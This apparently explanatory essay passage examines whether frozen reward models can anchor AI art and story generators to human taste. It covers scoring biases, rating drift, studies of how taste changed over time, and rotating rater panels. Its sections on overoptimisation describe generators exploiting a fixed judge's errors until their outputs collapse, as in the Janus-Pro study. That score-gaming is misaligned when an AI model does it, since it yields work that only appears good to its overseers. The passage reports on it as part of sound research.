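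Reddit votes are a rough substitute for a direct choice between two stories. Earlier stories have longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the more popular story appeared later. They also required a clear gap in votes and balanced the pairs by length, since longer stories had won 65% of the time. A small reward model trained without the date filter reached only about 65% accuracy on the test pairs. One trained without length balancing reached about 70% and strongly favoured the longer story. Freezing either model would have preserved a bias from Reddit voting. With all the filters, the best reward model picked the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general chatbot.

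*EnGRICH* (October 2026) still includes the LitBench training pairs in the data mixture for a new judge. The pairs tie that judge to the preferences of readers from before AI text was widespread, but those readers were Reddit users, who reportedly skew male, educated and middle-aged. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, the winning stories often had a surprising twist or a clever punchline. Literary standards also change over decades, so even a perfect record of these readers' preferences would become outdated.

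Newer story judges rely less on human choices. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained its judge on roughly 100,000 pairs of stories, but only about 6,000 compare two human stories by how many people read them. About 30,000 pair a human story with an AI rewrite and treat the original as better. In more than half of the pairs, a language model chose between two AI stories. *Rewarding Creativity* likewise trains its story judge partly on the consensus of stronger AI models. A developer who wants to preserve the preferences of readers who hadn't encountered AI fiction would need to leave out most of this data.

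### Newer generators make unfamiliar work

HPSv3's data came largely from older generators, so its scores are less reliable for images from newer ones. *HPSv3++* shows examples in which HPSv3 gives high scores to poor or off-topic images and low scores to better images from newer models.

The problem also gets worse during training. *HPSv3++* reports that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for images made for the same prompt falls from 1.07 early in training to 0.82 later. The generator learns from which images score above their group's average, so when the scores are closer together, scoring errors can more easily change which images those are. Some narrowing is natural, though, because the images also become more alike during training. The updated model's standard deviation rises from 1.23 to 2.67, but its developers explicitly trained it to spread its scores out, so the rise alone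 doesn't show that it judges images better.

Its agreement with human choices is better evidence:

| Test set | HPSv3 | HPSv3++ | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.8% | 66.0% | −0.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 72.2% | 70.5% | −1.7 |
| GenAI-Bench | 70.8% | 76.3% | +5.5 |
| HPDv3 | 76.9% | 86.7% | +9.8 |

ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic are older collections, and HPDv3 is the collection that HPSv3's developers built. In a separate test, HPSv3++'s developers trained the generator Qwen-Image once on HPSv3 and once on HPSv3++. Twelve people compared the results on 100 prompts and preferred the version trained on HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time. This suggests that the older reward model was limiting a newer generator, at least by those people's standards.

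An older family of scorers has a more specific weakness. Many build on CLIP or BLIP, models that measure how well a picture matches a caption. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, found that these scorers mark images down for rich detail that the prompt didn't mention. They explain this with an approximate formula. Write $I(t)$ for the information in the text, $I(v)$ for the information in the image, and $I(v;t)$ for what the two share. The score is then roughly

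$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}}$$

Suppose a prompt contains four units of information and two images show all four. The plain image, with five units in total, scores 0.89, while the detailed one, with sixteen, scores 0.50. An early generator that often left out part of the prompt could raise its score by including more of it. Once a generator reliably includes everything the prompt asks for, further detail only lowers the score.

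Ba and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a recent version of Stable Diffusion on CLIP's score. Stable Diffusion's rating from a separate aesthetic model fell from 6.29 to 5.18, and they describe the run as a crash. HPSv3 uses a different kind of underlying model, so this formula doesn't explain its errors on newer images.

Ba and colleagues' remedy needs more caution. They asked a language model to enrich 360,000 prompts, generated images from the results, and labelled those images as better than the older ones people had compared. Against the images people had preferred, their new judge ranks the enriched image first 100% of the time, compared with 75% for PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic. But the enriched images are best by definition, so the judge may have learned to recognise where they came from. It may have fixed a real bias against detail, but on pairs that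 people had actually compared, its best version matched their choices 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.8% for PickScore.

The evidence for stories is weaker. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts using two OpenAI models, then used their Reddit-trained judge to pick the best and worst of each set. Crowd-workers preferred the story ranked best 57% of the time and the one ranked worst 41%, a small margin between the top and bottom of 64 stories. The judge may have done poorly because AI stories differ from one another in ways that Reddit votes didn't measure. But the crowd-workers weren't Reddit users, and their individual choices are noisier than a vote total, which could also explain the small margin.

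### Pushing the score too far

Overoptimisation is a separate problem, because it can happen even when the frozen judge scores the generator's ordinary work accurately. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and after the easy improvements run out, the generator increasingly produces works that the judge overrates.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this using one large reward model, which they called the gold model, instead of paying thousands of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model never changed, changing taste could not explain any decline in its scores.

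They tried two methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling produces $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the generator. Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

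$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model, and $\alpha$ here is unrelated to the penalty weight used earlier. The first term describes the early gain and the second the growing damage. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping point, which is $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at twice that distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times that distance for reinforcement learning. The smaller model's own score generally keeps rising after the gold score has turned down, so it can't be used to tell when to stop.

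Ordinary random error can't explain the decline in quality. If a score is true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, quality still rises by about half a point, on average, for each extra point of score. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently at the extremes. This could happen if a reward model learned from ordinary pictures that brighter is better, then scored images from a generator that could make everything extremely bright.

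Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty is a standard part of the procedure, but it worked much like stopping early, because the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was about the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds, developers still need something other than the frozen model's score to decide when to stop training.

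These experiments used GPT-3 models answering general instructions, so the exact curves may not fit stories or pictures. But the overall shape has held up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model. So freezing the comparisons instead of a reward model fitted to them doesn't remove the problem.

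In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small image generator, Janus-Pro, using an earlier version of HPSv3 as the reward model. The reward and a separate aesthetic score rose, but the images matched their prompts less well. Soon after 1,200 training steps, the measurements began to collapse. The images became oversaturated and contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

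Most of those measurements came from other models, but Hong and colleagues also collected 202 pairs in which human annotators had marked one image as free of such defects and the other as defective. The reward model they had used in training gave the clean image a higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, barely better than chance. ImageReward, a model trained on the collection of the same name, did so in 68% of pairs, and an aesthetic scorer did so in only 42%, which is worse than chance.

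Combining that reward model with one that checks for the requested objects slowed the damage but didn't stop it. A judge tuned on about 200 example images to detect defects worked better. It recognised the clean image 80% of the time, and adding it to the reward raised a realism score from 0.45 to 0.58, while an aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Repairing a frozen judge this way seems fairly safe for an anchor, because few people's taste depends on defects such as a hole in a tennis racket.

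Even without the defect detector, training on a frozen judge still raised the generator's overall score on the same benchmark from 0.28 to 0.36. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that developers limit the problem by stopping training before the collapse, which does not remove its causes.

A developer could use fresh human comparisons to work out why a frozen reward model is failing. If the model's scores don't match people's preferences for a new generator's images before the generator is trained on those scores, the images are probably too unfamiliar to the model. If the mismatch appears only after that training, overoptimisation is more likely. If today's raters reverse many of the choices in the original data, taste may have changed, though different raters could also produce that result.

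### Whose taste gets frozen

Better coverage and careful stopping would make a frozen judge more accurate, but that accuracy is measured against the choices a particular group made under particular instructions. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian et al., 2026) tests how this affects people who deliberately ask for something most viewers wouldn't like.

They took 300 ordinary captions and had an AI model rewrite each to ask for two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as blur, darkness or clashing colours. Ten image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewrite. The reward models received the rewritten prompt and scored both pictures. Another AI model decided which picture fitted the prompt better, and its ratings agreed strongly with those of human raters. The share of pairs in which each model gave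 that picture the higher score was:

| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP, without preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP, without preference training | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

The first two rows show that the prompts weren't too complicated, since models that only match pictures to text could usually find the right picture. HPSv3 did worse than chance, so it tended to score the attractive picture that didn't match the request above the one that did.

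HPSv3's annotation instructions may explain part of this. They told annotators to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, and not to judge a picture only on how well it fitted the text. A reward model that learned this rule would sometimes prefer a more beautiful picture to one that fitted the prompt better. Guo and colleagues accept that the models do what their developers intended, but they object to that aim.

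Training passes the preference on to the generator. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux trained partly on HPSv2.1. In about 64% of cases, its picture for an unusual prompt fitted that prompt no better than its picture for the ordinary caption did. Flux Krea followed the unusual prompts best among the Flux models. Its developers tuned it to their own team's taste and partly to avoid an "AI look". Preference training doesn't have to cause this much narrowing, though Krea also started from a less heavily tuned model.

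The same pattern appears with emotion. Guo and colleagues report on their conference poster that, for prompts specifying anger, HPSv3 scored the happy version of a face higher 81% of the time. A generator trained on that reward for long enough would presumably illustrate tragedies poorly.

Famous paintings score badly too. HPSv3 gives Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while polished AI images typically get 10 to 15. Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 real artworks, which came out well below AI images and, on some reward models, even below images from early generators. Paintings are partly outside HPSv3's training data, whose real images are mostly photographs. Its developers had also found that a popular aesthetic scorer strongly favoured oil paintings, so they retrained the scorer before using it to select those photographs. That correction was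 sensible for a photo collection, but it shows how a filtering choice can affect a reward.

Reward models show a similar bias when judging stories. Xia and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick out which of four stories people preferred. Existing models did much worse when a human had written the preferred story and AI had written the other three. A frozen model with this bias would keep rewarding a generator for sounding like AI, even if readers never came to like it.

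If few users want an ugly picture, it is reasonable for the default to please most people. That doesn't justify giving a bright, cheerful picture to a user who has explicitly asked for blur or grief. Guo and colleagues propose a setting that lets users weaken the aesthetic preference or turn it off.

They also worry that viewers will come to treat the polished look as normal and choose it in the next round of comparisons. A frozen judge is not trained on new comparisons, but HPSv3 already has much of that preference.

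Frozen reward models also contain unintended preferences. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Bias at the End of the Score* without retraining any generator. An image generator starts from random noise, and changing the noise changes the picture. Using a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", they started with noise that produced a person of a particular apparent race, then repeatedly adjusted the noise to raise a reward model's score. A classifier built from photographs of people who had stated their own race labelled the person's race before and after the adjustments.

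When Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted images to raise their scores under HPS, a predecessor of HPSv3, an average of 89.2% of people who had started out as Asian, Black or Latino were then classified as White. The average was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Any adjustment causes some change. When they instead increased fine visual detail, which doesn't involve human preferences, the average was about 20%, close to the 21% for PickScore.

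Raising PickScore increased the rate of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. This may be partly because its data came from anonymous visitors to a public web app. The HPS developers had used a language model to remove bias from their prompts, but their reward model still shifted race the most.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from raters. CLIP alone shifts race more than the neutral goal does, so some bias was present before anyone collected preferences. PickScore also builds on CLIP but shows almost none of the racial shift, which suggests the comparisons or the training matter too. Reward models also tended to score women higher in occupations where more women work and men higher where more men work. A frozen reward model would keep those patterns even after the workforce changed.

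Abdel Magid and colleagues used three fast generators and classified race with software, so the exact percentages may not carry over to full training. But the direction of the bias is worrying for anyone who plans to freeze a reward model for years. A developer would need to test the model for this kind of bias before freezing it, because nothing later in the procedure would correct the bias.

### Adding new labels while keeping old judgments

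HPSv3++ tries to cover newer images without starting again. It uses six images for each of about 185,000 prompts, all generated by Qwen-Image, a model whose images HPSv3 had not been trained on. People compared two of the six at a time and judged separately which looked better and which followed the prompt more closely.

This produced about 309,000 labels. The developers checked each one with two automated judges, a general vision model and the old HPSv3, and discarded a label only if both disagreed with the human. They describe this rule as conservative, but it removed about 97,000 labels, nearly a third. Many were probably mistakes, but if people had come to like something that both judges scored poorly, the rule would also remove the labels that recorded that preference.

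The next step protects the old judgments during training. A gradient is the direction in which to adjust a model's parameters so that it fits a batch of data better or worse. At each step, the developers compute $g_{\text{new}}$ from the new comparisons and $g_{\text{ref}}$ from a batch of the old ones. If the two agree, meaning that $g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}} > 0$, they use the new gradient as it is. Otherwise they use

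$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

which removes the part of the update that would make the model fit the old comparisons worse. With two parameters, suppose the old data give the gradient (1, 0) and the new data give (−1, 2). The new data would move the first parameter in the wrong direction for the old data, so the method drops that part and applies (0, 2).

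This method works well for adding judgments about unfamiliar pictures but poorly for following a change of mind about familiar ones, because it removes whatever in the new choices contradicts the old ones. That may be what a developer wants from an anchor. It protects the old choices only approximately, since it uses one batch at a time and holds only for small steps. After this stage, the model agreed with 76.5% of the HPDv3 comparisons, slightly below the 77.6% for a version of HPSv3 built on the same newer vision model.

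Nearly all of the gain on HPDv3 came in a second stage, which raised agreement to 86.7%. In this stage, the developers alternated between training the judge on human comparisons and on unlabelled images from generators of different strengths and from different points in training. They rewarded the judge for spreading its scores apart and for keeping groups of images in order. They also added a component that estimates a generator's capability from its image. HPDv3 often compares images from different generators, so the judge may have improved partly by recognising which generator made each one. If so, it could favour the look of newer generators regardless of the quality of a particular picture.

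The second stage also weakens the separation between judge and generator. Some of the unlabelled images came from generators that the developers had trained using the first-stage judge. The finished judge therefore learned partly from output that its earlier version had shaped, which is a mild form of the loop a frozen judge is supposed to prevent. The finished judge also takes the generator's stage of training as an input, although a fixed standard shouldn't depend on how long the generator has trained. When the developers kept the images the same and changed only this input, the average spread of scores for one old generator rose from 0.72 to 1.05.

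HPSv3++ can still anchor a single training run, because a developer can freeze its parameters before the run begins so that the generator can't change them. But HPSv3 was already a compromised record of what people liked before they had seen much AI art, and HPSv3++ is a weaker one. Its judgments about the newest images come from people who had been exposed to image generators for years, and its predictions match the choices in the two older collections slightly less often than HPSv3's do.

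A developer could reduce these drawbacks of updating by asking people with little exposure to AI images to label the new pictures, and by keeping human labels even when the old judge disagrees. They could also keep an untouched copy of the original judge and check how often it and the updated judge rank the same old pictures differently. This would show how far the anchor had moved, but not whether the change was justified.

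## How fast a fixed standard of taste goes out of date

Newer generators can make a frozen judge inaccurate even if nobody's taste changes. But taste was changing long before generators existed, so a frozen judge may also lose accuracy on later work by people. Researchers can get some idea of how quickly this happens by fitting a model to old reviews or music charts from one period and testing it on those from another.

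### A century of poetry reviews

Underwood and Sellers (2016), in *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, ran this kind of test on English-language poetry from 1820 to 1919. They collected 360 volumes that selective periodicals such as the *Atlantic*, the *Edinburgh Review* and *Poetry* had noticed, nearly always in reviews, and 360 chosen at random from HathiTrust, a large digital library. They left out magazines that reviewed too many books for a review to mean much, and they kept authors in the reviewed group out of the random one.

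They then used logistic regression to estimate, from the words alone, how likely each volume was to come from the reviewed group:

$$P(\text{reviewed}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = b + \sum_{k=1}^{3200} w_k f_k$$

Here $f_k$ is how often word $k$ occurs in the volume, $w_k$ is the model's weight for that word, and $b$ is a constant. The model used the 3,200 most common words and ignored their order. Underwood and Sellers fitted it to the books of every poet but one, tested it on that poet's books, and repeated this for all 636 poets.

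Underwood and Sellers' single model of the whole century was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had planned to fit a new model for every twenty years, because literary histories describe at least one poetic revolution in this period and Yeats dated a revolt against Victorian diction to the 1890s. But splitting the century between two models did not improve accuracy. Models trained on a single quarter-century were still right about 76.8% of the time, on average, across all hundred years.

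The loss of 2.4 percentage points is only a rough measure of ageing. A quarter-century model is trained on far fewer books, which would lower its accuracy even if standards had stayed the same. But the average includes books from the model's own quarter-century, which should be the easiest to classify. It also includes models trained on later poems and tested on earlier ones, whereas a frozen judge is only used on later work. Even so, the loss should have been much larger if standards had been replaced every generation.

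The model gives high weights to concrete words and to bleak ones, such as "hollow", "blind" and "blank". It gives low weights to uplifting abstractions and to "we" and "our". Many of the volumes it ranks lowest are religious or patriotic verse meant to inspire. The difference isn't obvious from a short sample, though. Graduate students and professors who study the period identified the right group 64% of the time when Underwood and Sellers showed them single pages, even though they knew each book's date and learned after every guess whether they were right. The model used whole volumes, so the two figures don't show that it is better at the task than the experts.

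Accuracy was only 66.7% for volumes published before 1840, and it stayed low when Underwood and Sellers modelled those volumes separately. If the standard in the 1820s and 1830s had merely been different, a model fitted to those years should have been more accurate. Reviewers in those decades seem to have agreed less about style, although there were fewer periodicals to sample and many of the hard cases came from one, the *Quarterly Review*. A developer who froze a judge in a period like that would have a weak anchor.

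### Later poems score higher

A standard that lasts can still give misleading scores. When Underwood and Sellers trained a model only on volumes from 1845 to 1869, it rated volumes from the 1870s as more likely to be reviewed than the ones it had learned from. This was wrong, because they had spread the reviewed group and the comparison group similarly over the century, so later books were no more likely to be in the reviewed group. The scores rose because poets in general, including obscure ones, increasingly used the words that had marked reviewed poetry. The same upward drift appeared within each half and each quarter of the century, and their early work on fiction found something similar.

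They suggest two explanations, which could both be true. Poets may have imitated the work that critics noticed and slightly exaggerated its distinctive features. Or poetry may have been changing for other reasons, and readers in each decade favoured whatever looked least like the embarrassing recent past. The scores follow poets' dates of birth more closely than dates of publication, which may eventually help to distinguish between the explanations.

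Daprati, Iosa and Haggard (2009), in *A Dance to the Music of Time*, found a similar drift in ballet. They measured dancers' positions in photographs of Royal Ballet productions of *The Sleeping Beauty* from 1946 to 2004. The choreography stayed essentially the same, but the dancers raised their legs higher. In the arabesque penchée, the average angle rose from about 132 degrees in 1955 to 169 in 2004. Twelve people with little experience of dance then compared stick figures and plain four-sided shapes based on the photographs, and tended to prefer the later ones. Audiences may always have liked a more vertical line, which dancers gradually became able to produce, or they may have learned to like it by seeing it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it couldn't test the audience of 1946.

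Drift of this kind is fairly easy to correct. If every later volume gains 0.5 in $s$, a volume that would have had a 50% chance of review now gets 62%, but the order of the volumes within each decade doesn't change. Underwood and Sellers corrected for the drift by raising the cutoff between "reviewed" and "random" with the date of publication. With a fixed cutoff, accuracy for the century fell from 79.2% to 77.5%. To calculate the rising cutoff, they needed only the dates and scores of later books, not new reviews. A developer could similarly adjust a frozen judge by scoring recent human work, without asking anyone whose taste the generator might have changed. Training methods that compare a work only with others made for the same prompt wouldn't need the adjustment, since a uniform rise cancels out. The adjustment would matter if the developer compared new stories with old ones, because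 the new ones would start with an advantage.

A generator rewarded by such a model would move in the direction poets were already going. For a while its work might even look slightly ahead of its time, whereas people usually fear that a frozen judge will make work look dated. But poets changed their diction gradually over decades, with editors and readers deciding what to print and buy, and a training run could go much further in days. The formula gives the generator no reason to stop, because raising the frequency of "hollow" by a fixed amount always adds the same amount to $s$, however often the word already appears. A page containing little except "hollow", "blind" and "blank" could score very well. The 79.2% comes from poets who weren't trying to satisfy the model, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would judge a generator trained to do so.

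### What the poetry test can't measure

Being reviewed is an imperfect measure of quality, because a book counted as reviewed even if the critic hated it. Where reviewers made their opinion clear, though, it did correlate weakly with the model's predictions. The test also concerns only the coarse boundary between poetry that prominent magazines reviewed and poetry they mostly ignored. Training a modern generator usually requires a judge that can choose between two competent poems, and preferences at that level could change much faster than the coarse boundary.

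Word counts also miss rhyme and metre. Free verse was one of the most disputed changes of the period, and the model could not detect it directly. Some of the stability may therefore come from measuring a part of poetry that changed slowly. A judge that could recognise verse form might have been more accurate in 1850 and less accurate in 1915.

Nationality also complicates the result. The model classified 83.5% of American and Canadian writers correctly, but 74.7% of those from the United Kingdom and Ireland. HathiTrust draws mainly on large American libraries, so the random group contains more obscure Americans, and the model may partly have learned to recognise them. A smaller problem is that when the researchers couldn't find a reviewed book, they used another by the same author, according to *Code, data, and metadata to support replication of the results*.

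Fiction gives a similar picture with lower accuracy. Underwood (2017), in *Finding the great divide*, reports that a model of reviewed fiction was right about 72.5% of the time from 1850 to 1949, with no consistent trend when he divided the century into parts. But he also found that the correlation between critical prestige and rough estimates of authors' sales was fairly strong in 1850–74 and only weak by 1925–49. A model trained on critical attention in the earlier period would also have roughly predicted sales. Seventy-five years later, it might still have identified the kind of novel critics discussed, but it would have predicted sales much less well. Whether a frozen model is out of date can therefore depend on what it is used to predict.

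### Last year's hits

Popular music seems to change faster. In *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs*, Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 500,000 songs released in the UK between 1985 and 2015 and tried to predict which would reach the top 100. They described each song by 18 features that software estimated from the recording, such as mood, danceability, genre and whether the singer was male or female. For each year, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on that year's songs and tested it on songs from 2014. Each test used equal numbers of hits and other songs, so guessing would again be right half the time.

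The model trained on 2013 was the most accurate of the single-year models, at 74%. Models trained on 2010–2013 did better than those trained on earlier years. Pooling 2009–2013 gave 75%, but extending the data back to 2004 or 1985 lowered accuracy to 70%. More data usually helps a model, so it probably learned rules from the older songs that no longer applied. For example, rock songs became less likely to chart from the early 2000s.

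Interiano and colleagues conclude that musical fashion is relatively short-lived, but their evidence comes mostly from predicting 2014 hits. When they predicted hits from 1994 and 2004, accuracy was lower and the advantage of training on recent data was less clear. They suggest that the data became much better after 2005. If so, some of the apparent ageing in the 2014 test may reflect poor records of older songs rather than changing taste.

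Accuracy rose to about 85% when Interiano and colleagues added whether the artist was a superstar, meaning that they had charted in the previous five years. With this information, models trained on older years also lost accuracy much more slowly. However, the researchers updated the list of superstars for every song they tested. Recent stars tended to have more hits for decades, even as the stars themselves changed. A frozen model that had memorised the stars of 1990 would have been nearly useless in 2014.

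A song's success may similarly depend on the previous year's music. INSEAD (2017) describes research on the US Hot 100 that measured how typical each song was of the songs that charted in the year before its release. Songs somewhat less typical than average tended to do better. A judge could use that rule for a long time if someone gave it each year's chart. Without new charts, it would keep rewarding songs for differing from music people had stopped listening to.

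Hits tended to be happier than other songs, yet songs in general became less happy over the thirty years. A frozen judge that favoured happy songs would therefore have given new music lower and lower scores, whereas the poetry model's scores rose. Danceability was more like the poets' diction, because hits were more danceable than other songs and the rest of music also became more danceable. A single judge could thus underrate new songs for happiness and overrate them for danceability.

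Chart music sounds different from one decade to the next. In *Measuring Cross-Cultural Style Diffusion Through Era Classification* (2026), models trained on US chart songs identified which of five decades a song came from 76.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This tests style rather than taste, since many people enjoy music from several decades. The same models dated Korean hits of the 1970s about four to six years too early, and on most models that gap had largely closed by the 2000s, so a standard that is five years old in one country may be current in another.

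### A reward model that aged in a month

The clearest recent test of a reward model over time comes from Meta's role-playing chatbots, which are closer to fiction than most chatbots. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, either after reading a finished conversation or while chatting themselves. The team collected the comparisons in dated batches and kept the reward model from each stage. The table compares a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 with one trained on all the data up to December.

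| Batch | September model, finished chats | December model, finished chats | September model, live chats | December model, live chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 64.4% |
| October | 57.2% | 73.5% | 50.3% | 63.1% |
| November | 55.8% | 75.4% | 50.0% | 64.8% |
| December | 57.5% | 74.2% | 51.3% | 66.9% |

The September model's accuracy fell by about 15 points on finished chats in less than a month, and on live chats it was soon no better than chance. That would be very fast for a change in taste, and accuracy then stayed roughly level for two more months, when a gradual change should have kept lowering it. The December model also agreed with the September choices at least as well as the September model had, so the later choices apparently added to the earlier ones instead of contradicting them.

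Meta was releasing new versions of the chatbot throughout this period, so the September model probably failed mainly because it was judging unfamiliar replies and conversations. Nie and colleagues also attribute the lack of conflict between batches to their instructions to annotators, which barely changed. Those instructions would have helped keep the standard steady even if users' own taste was changing.

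Other recent work suggests that fixed models do go out of date, but it is harder to apply to art. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, models of people whose preferences were changing became less accurate over time in three of four settings. *Anchoring Trends* (2025) describes severe drops in performance when models that predict social media popularity are applied to later posts. Popularity on social media depends on what else is circulating that week, as well as on what people like.

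The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which is already available to developers, estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found that most of the predictor's training images date from before 2012. That doesn't prove that its scores are out of date, but it learned from average ratings, and in one of its source collections the photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional. If new tastes begin with work that a few people love and others dislike, a model trained on averages would contain little information about them.

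### Why poetry looks slower than pop

The studies' different time spans could explain part of the difference between poetry and pop. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, found that human technologies appear to change faster when measured over shorter intervals, which would happen if many changes reverse themselves. For example, if songs get faster one year and slow back down the next, yearly measurements show a lot of change, but a single measurement across both years shows none. The music study used one-year training periods, while the poetry study used 25-year periods, which would smooth out many passing fashions.

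A study by Armand Leroi and colleagues suggests that pop has reversals like these. According to Scientific American, they measured 17,094 songs from the US Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010, along with other cultural products, and found that modern culture generally changes no faster than many animal populations. Inside Science adds that trends varied a lot in the short term but tended to revert over longer periods. So the broad character of pop may be fairly durable, even though last year's hits are a poor guide to next year's.

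Taste also doesn't change at a constant rate. Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of popular music*, found that US chart music changed continuously, with bursts of much faster change. A judge frozen just before a burst would go out of date quickly, and its accuracy in quieter years wouldn't predict this. Goethe University's *Music charts are increasingly short lived* describes marked changes since the early 1990s in how album charts behave in four countries, so estimates from earlier decades may overstate how long a fixed standard stays accurate.

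How fast a standard goes out of date probably depends more on what the judges had to predict than on the art form. A judgment about whether writing is worth a serious magazine's attention can last for decades, especially if it rests on broad qualities and compares works from the same period. A prediction of which songs will be popular goes out of date within a few years, because it depends on who is famous and what listeners have just heard. It isn't clear how long a judgment between two good stories lasts. That distinction is finer than the one in the poetry study, but it needn't depend on the year's fashions as a chart position does.

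Changing taste is therefore unlikely to be the main problem for a literary generator whose judge is frozen for a year or two. Overoptimisation and unfamiliar output could do damage much sooner. A pop music generator rewarded for matching current taste would need new judgments nearly every year, and by then many of the potential raters may have been listening to its songs.

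## Rotating raters who have not seen the generator's work

A developer can keep recruiting raters who haven't seen the generator's work, which provides new judgments every year from people whose taste the generator hasn't influenced. Each rater judges a few works and then leaves the panel, and someone new takes their place. The generator may still change the taste of the people it reaches, but those people no longer decide its reward.

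### Running the panel

For a service that generates short stories, the developer would:

1. Write down what counts as exposure, such as having used the generator or having read more than five of its stories in the past year.
2. Screen recruits against that definition, using account records as well as questions.
3. Show each person a few pairs of stories that the public hasn't seen, without telling them who wrote the stories or what anyone else thought.
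4. Retire that person before their own rating work exposes them.
5. Recruit a replacement from the same population by the same method, and refit the reward model on the new comparisons.

Under the definition in step 1, each rater can read at most five generated stories, which is enough to compare two pairs. Gao and colleagues' reward models were hardly better than chance with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, and collecting that many would take 1,000 raters. A set the size of LitBench's training data would take almost 22,000 raters, and more if several people judged each pair, which may be necessary because general readers often disagree. A developer might therefore use the panel to check or adjust an existing reward model instead of training a new one.

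A looser definition of "unexposed" would make recruiting cheaper but would admit raters who already know the generator's style. A very strict definition, such as never having read any AI text, would leave few eligible raters, and they would probably be unusual in other ways.

Asking people about their exposure isn't enough. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran a website called Music Lab where 14,341 people could listen to songs by little-known bands. They also asked participants how well they knew several bands, including a made-up one called Peter on Fire. About 14% said they had heard of it, and another 2% said they knew it pretty well. False claims like these would only lead a developer to exclude some suitable raters. Unreported exposure is worse, and it seems likely with songs that nobody has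 labelled as AI. Boyes (2016), in *Brain power*, quotes psychologists' warning that asking people whether they have done a study before misses some who have, including some whose behaviour was changed a great deal by taking part.

People may also lie to get paid work. Music Lab dealt with this by letting everyone take part and excluding suspect data afterwards, such as data from anyone who said a friend had told them about a particular song. A developer could likewise pay every recruit and quietly discard the judgments of those who turn out to have seen the generator's work.

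### Separating the generator's influence from other changes

Unlike a frozen reward model, a rotating panel judges the latest works by current taste. Ratings from listeners recruited in 2010 would presumably have reflected rock's decline in the UK charts, which a model frozen in 1995 could not have taken into account.

The panel also lets researchers estimate how much of a change in taste the generator caused. Suppose 45% of people prefer style A to style B before the generator's release. A year later, 50% of unexposed people and 62% of exposed people prefer A, while a frozen model would still predict 45%. If the two groups would otherwise have had the same taste, the natural preference shift is 5 points and the induced preference shift is 12.

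The two groups often differ in other ways, though. People who choose to use a music generator probably already liked that sort of music, so part of the 12-point difference could have existed before they heard any of its songs. To rule this out, the developer has to choose at random who hears them.

Google's search-ads team used random assignment to measure a similar effect, namely whether the ads people saw made them more or less willing to click on ads later. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why an ordinary experiment can't easily measure this. If one group gets the usual ads and another gets more of them, the groups click differently partly because they are seeing different ads that day. This immediate difference is often much larger than the effect of ads seen earlier, and it varies with the season and other changes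 to the system.

One solution was to run the experiment for months and then show both groups identical ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had seen before. But this gave no results until the experiment was over, so the team added a daily comparison. Each day they gave the new ads to a random sample from a large pool of users who nearly always got the usual ads. They compared this sample with people who saw the same new ads that day but had been getting them all along.

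They did this for ten changes to Google's ads. In each case, the long-exposed group's willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the direction depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before. Partly because of these results, Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years.

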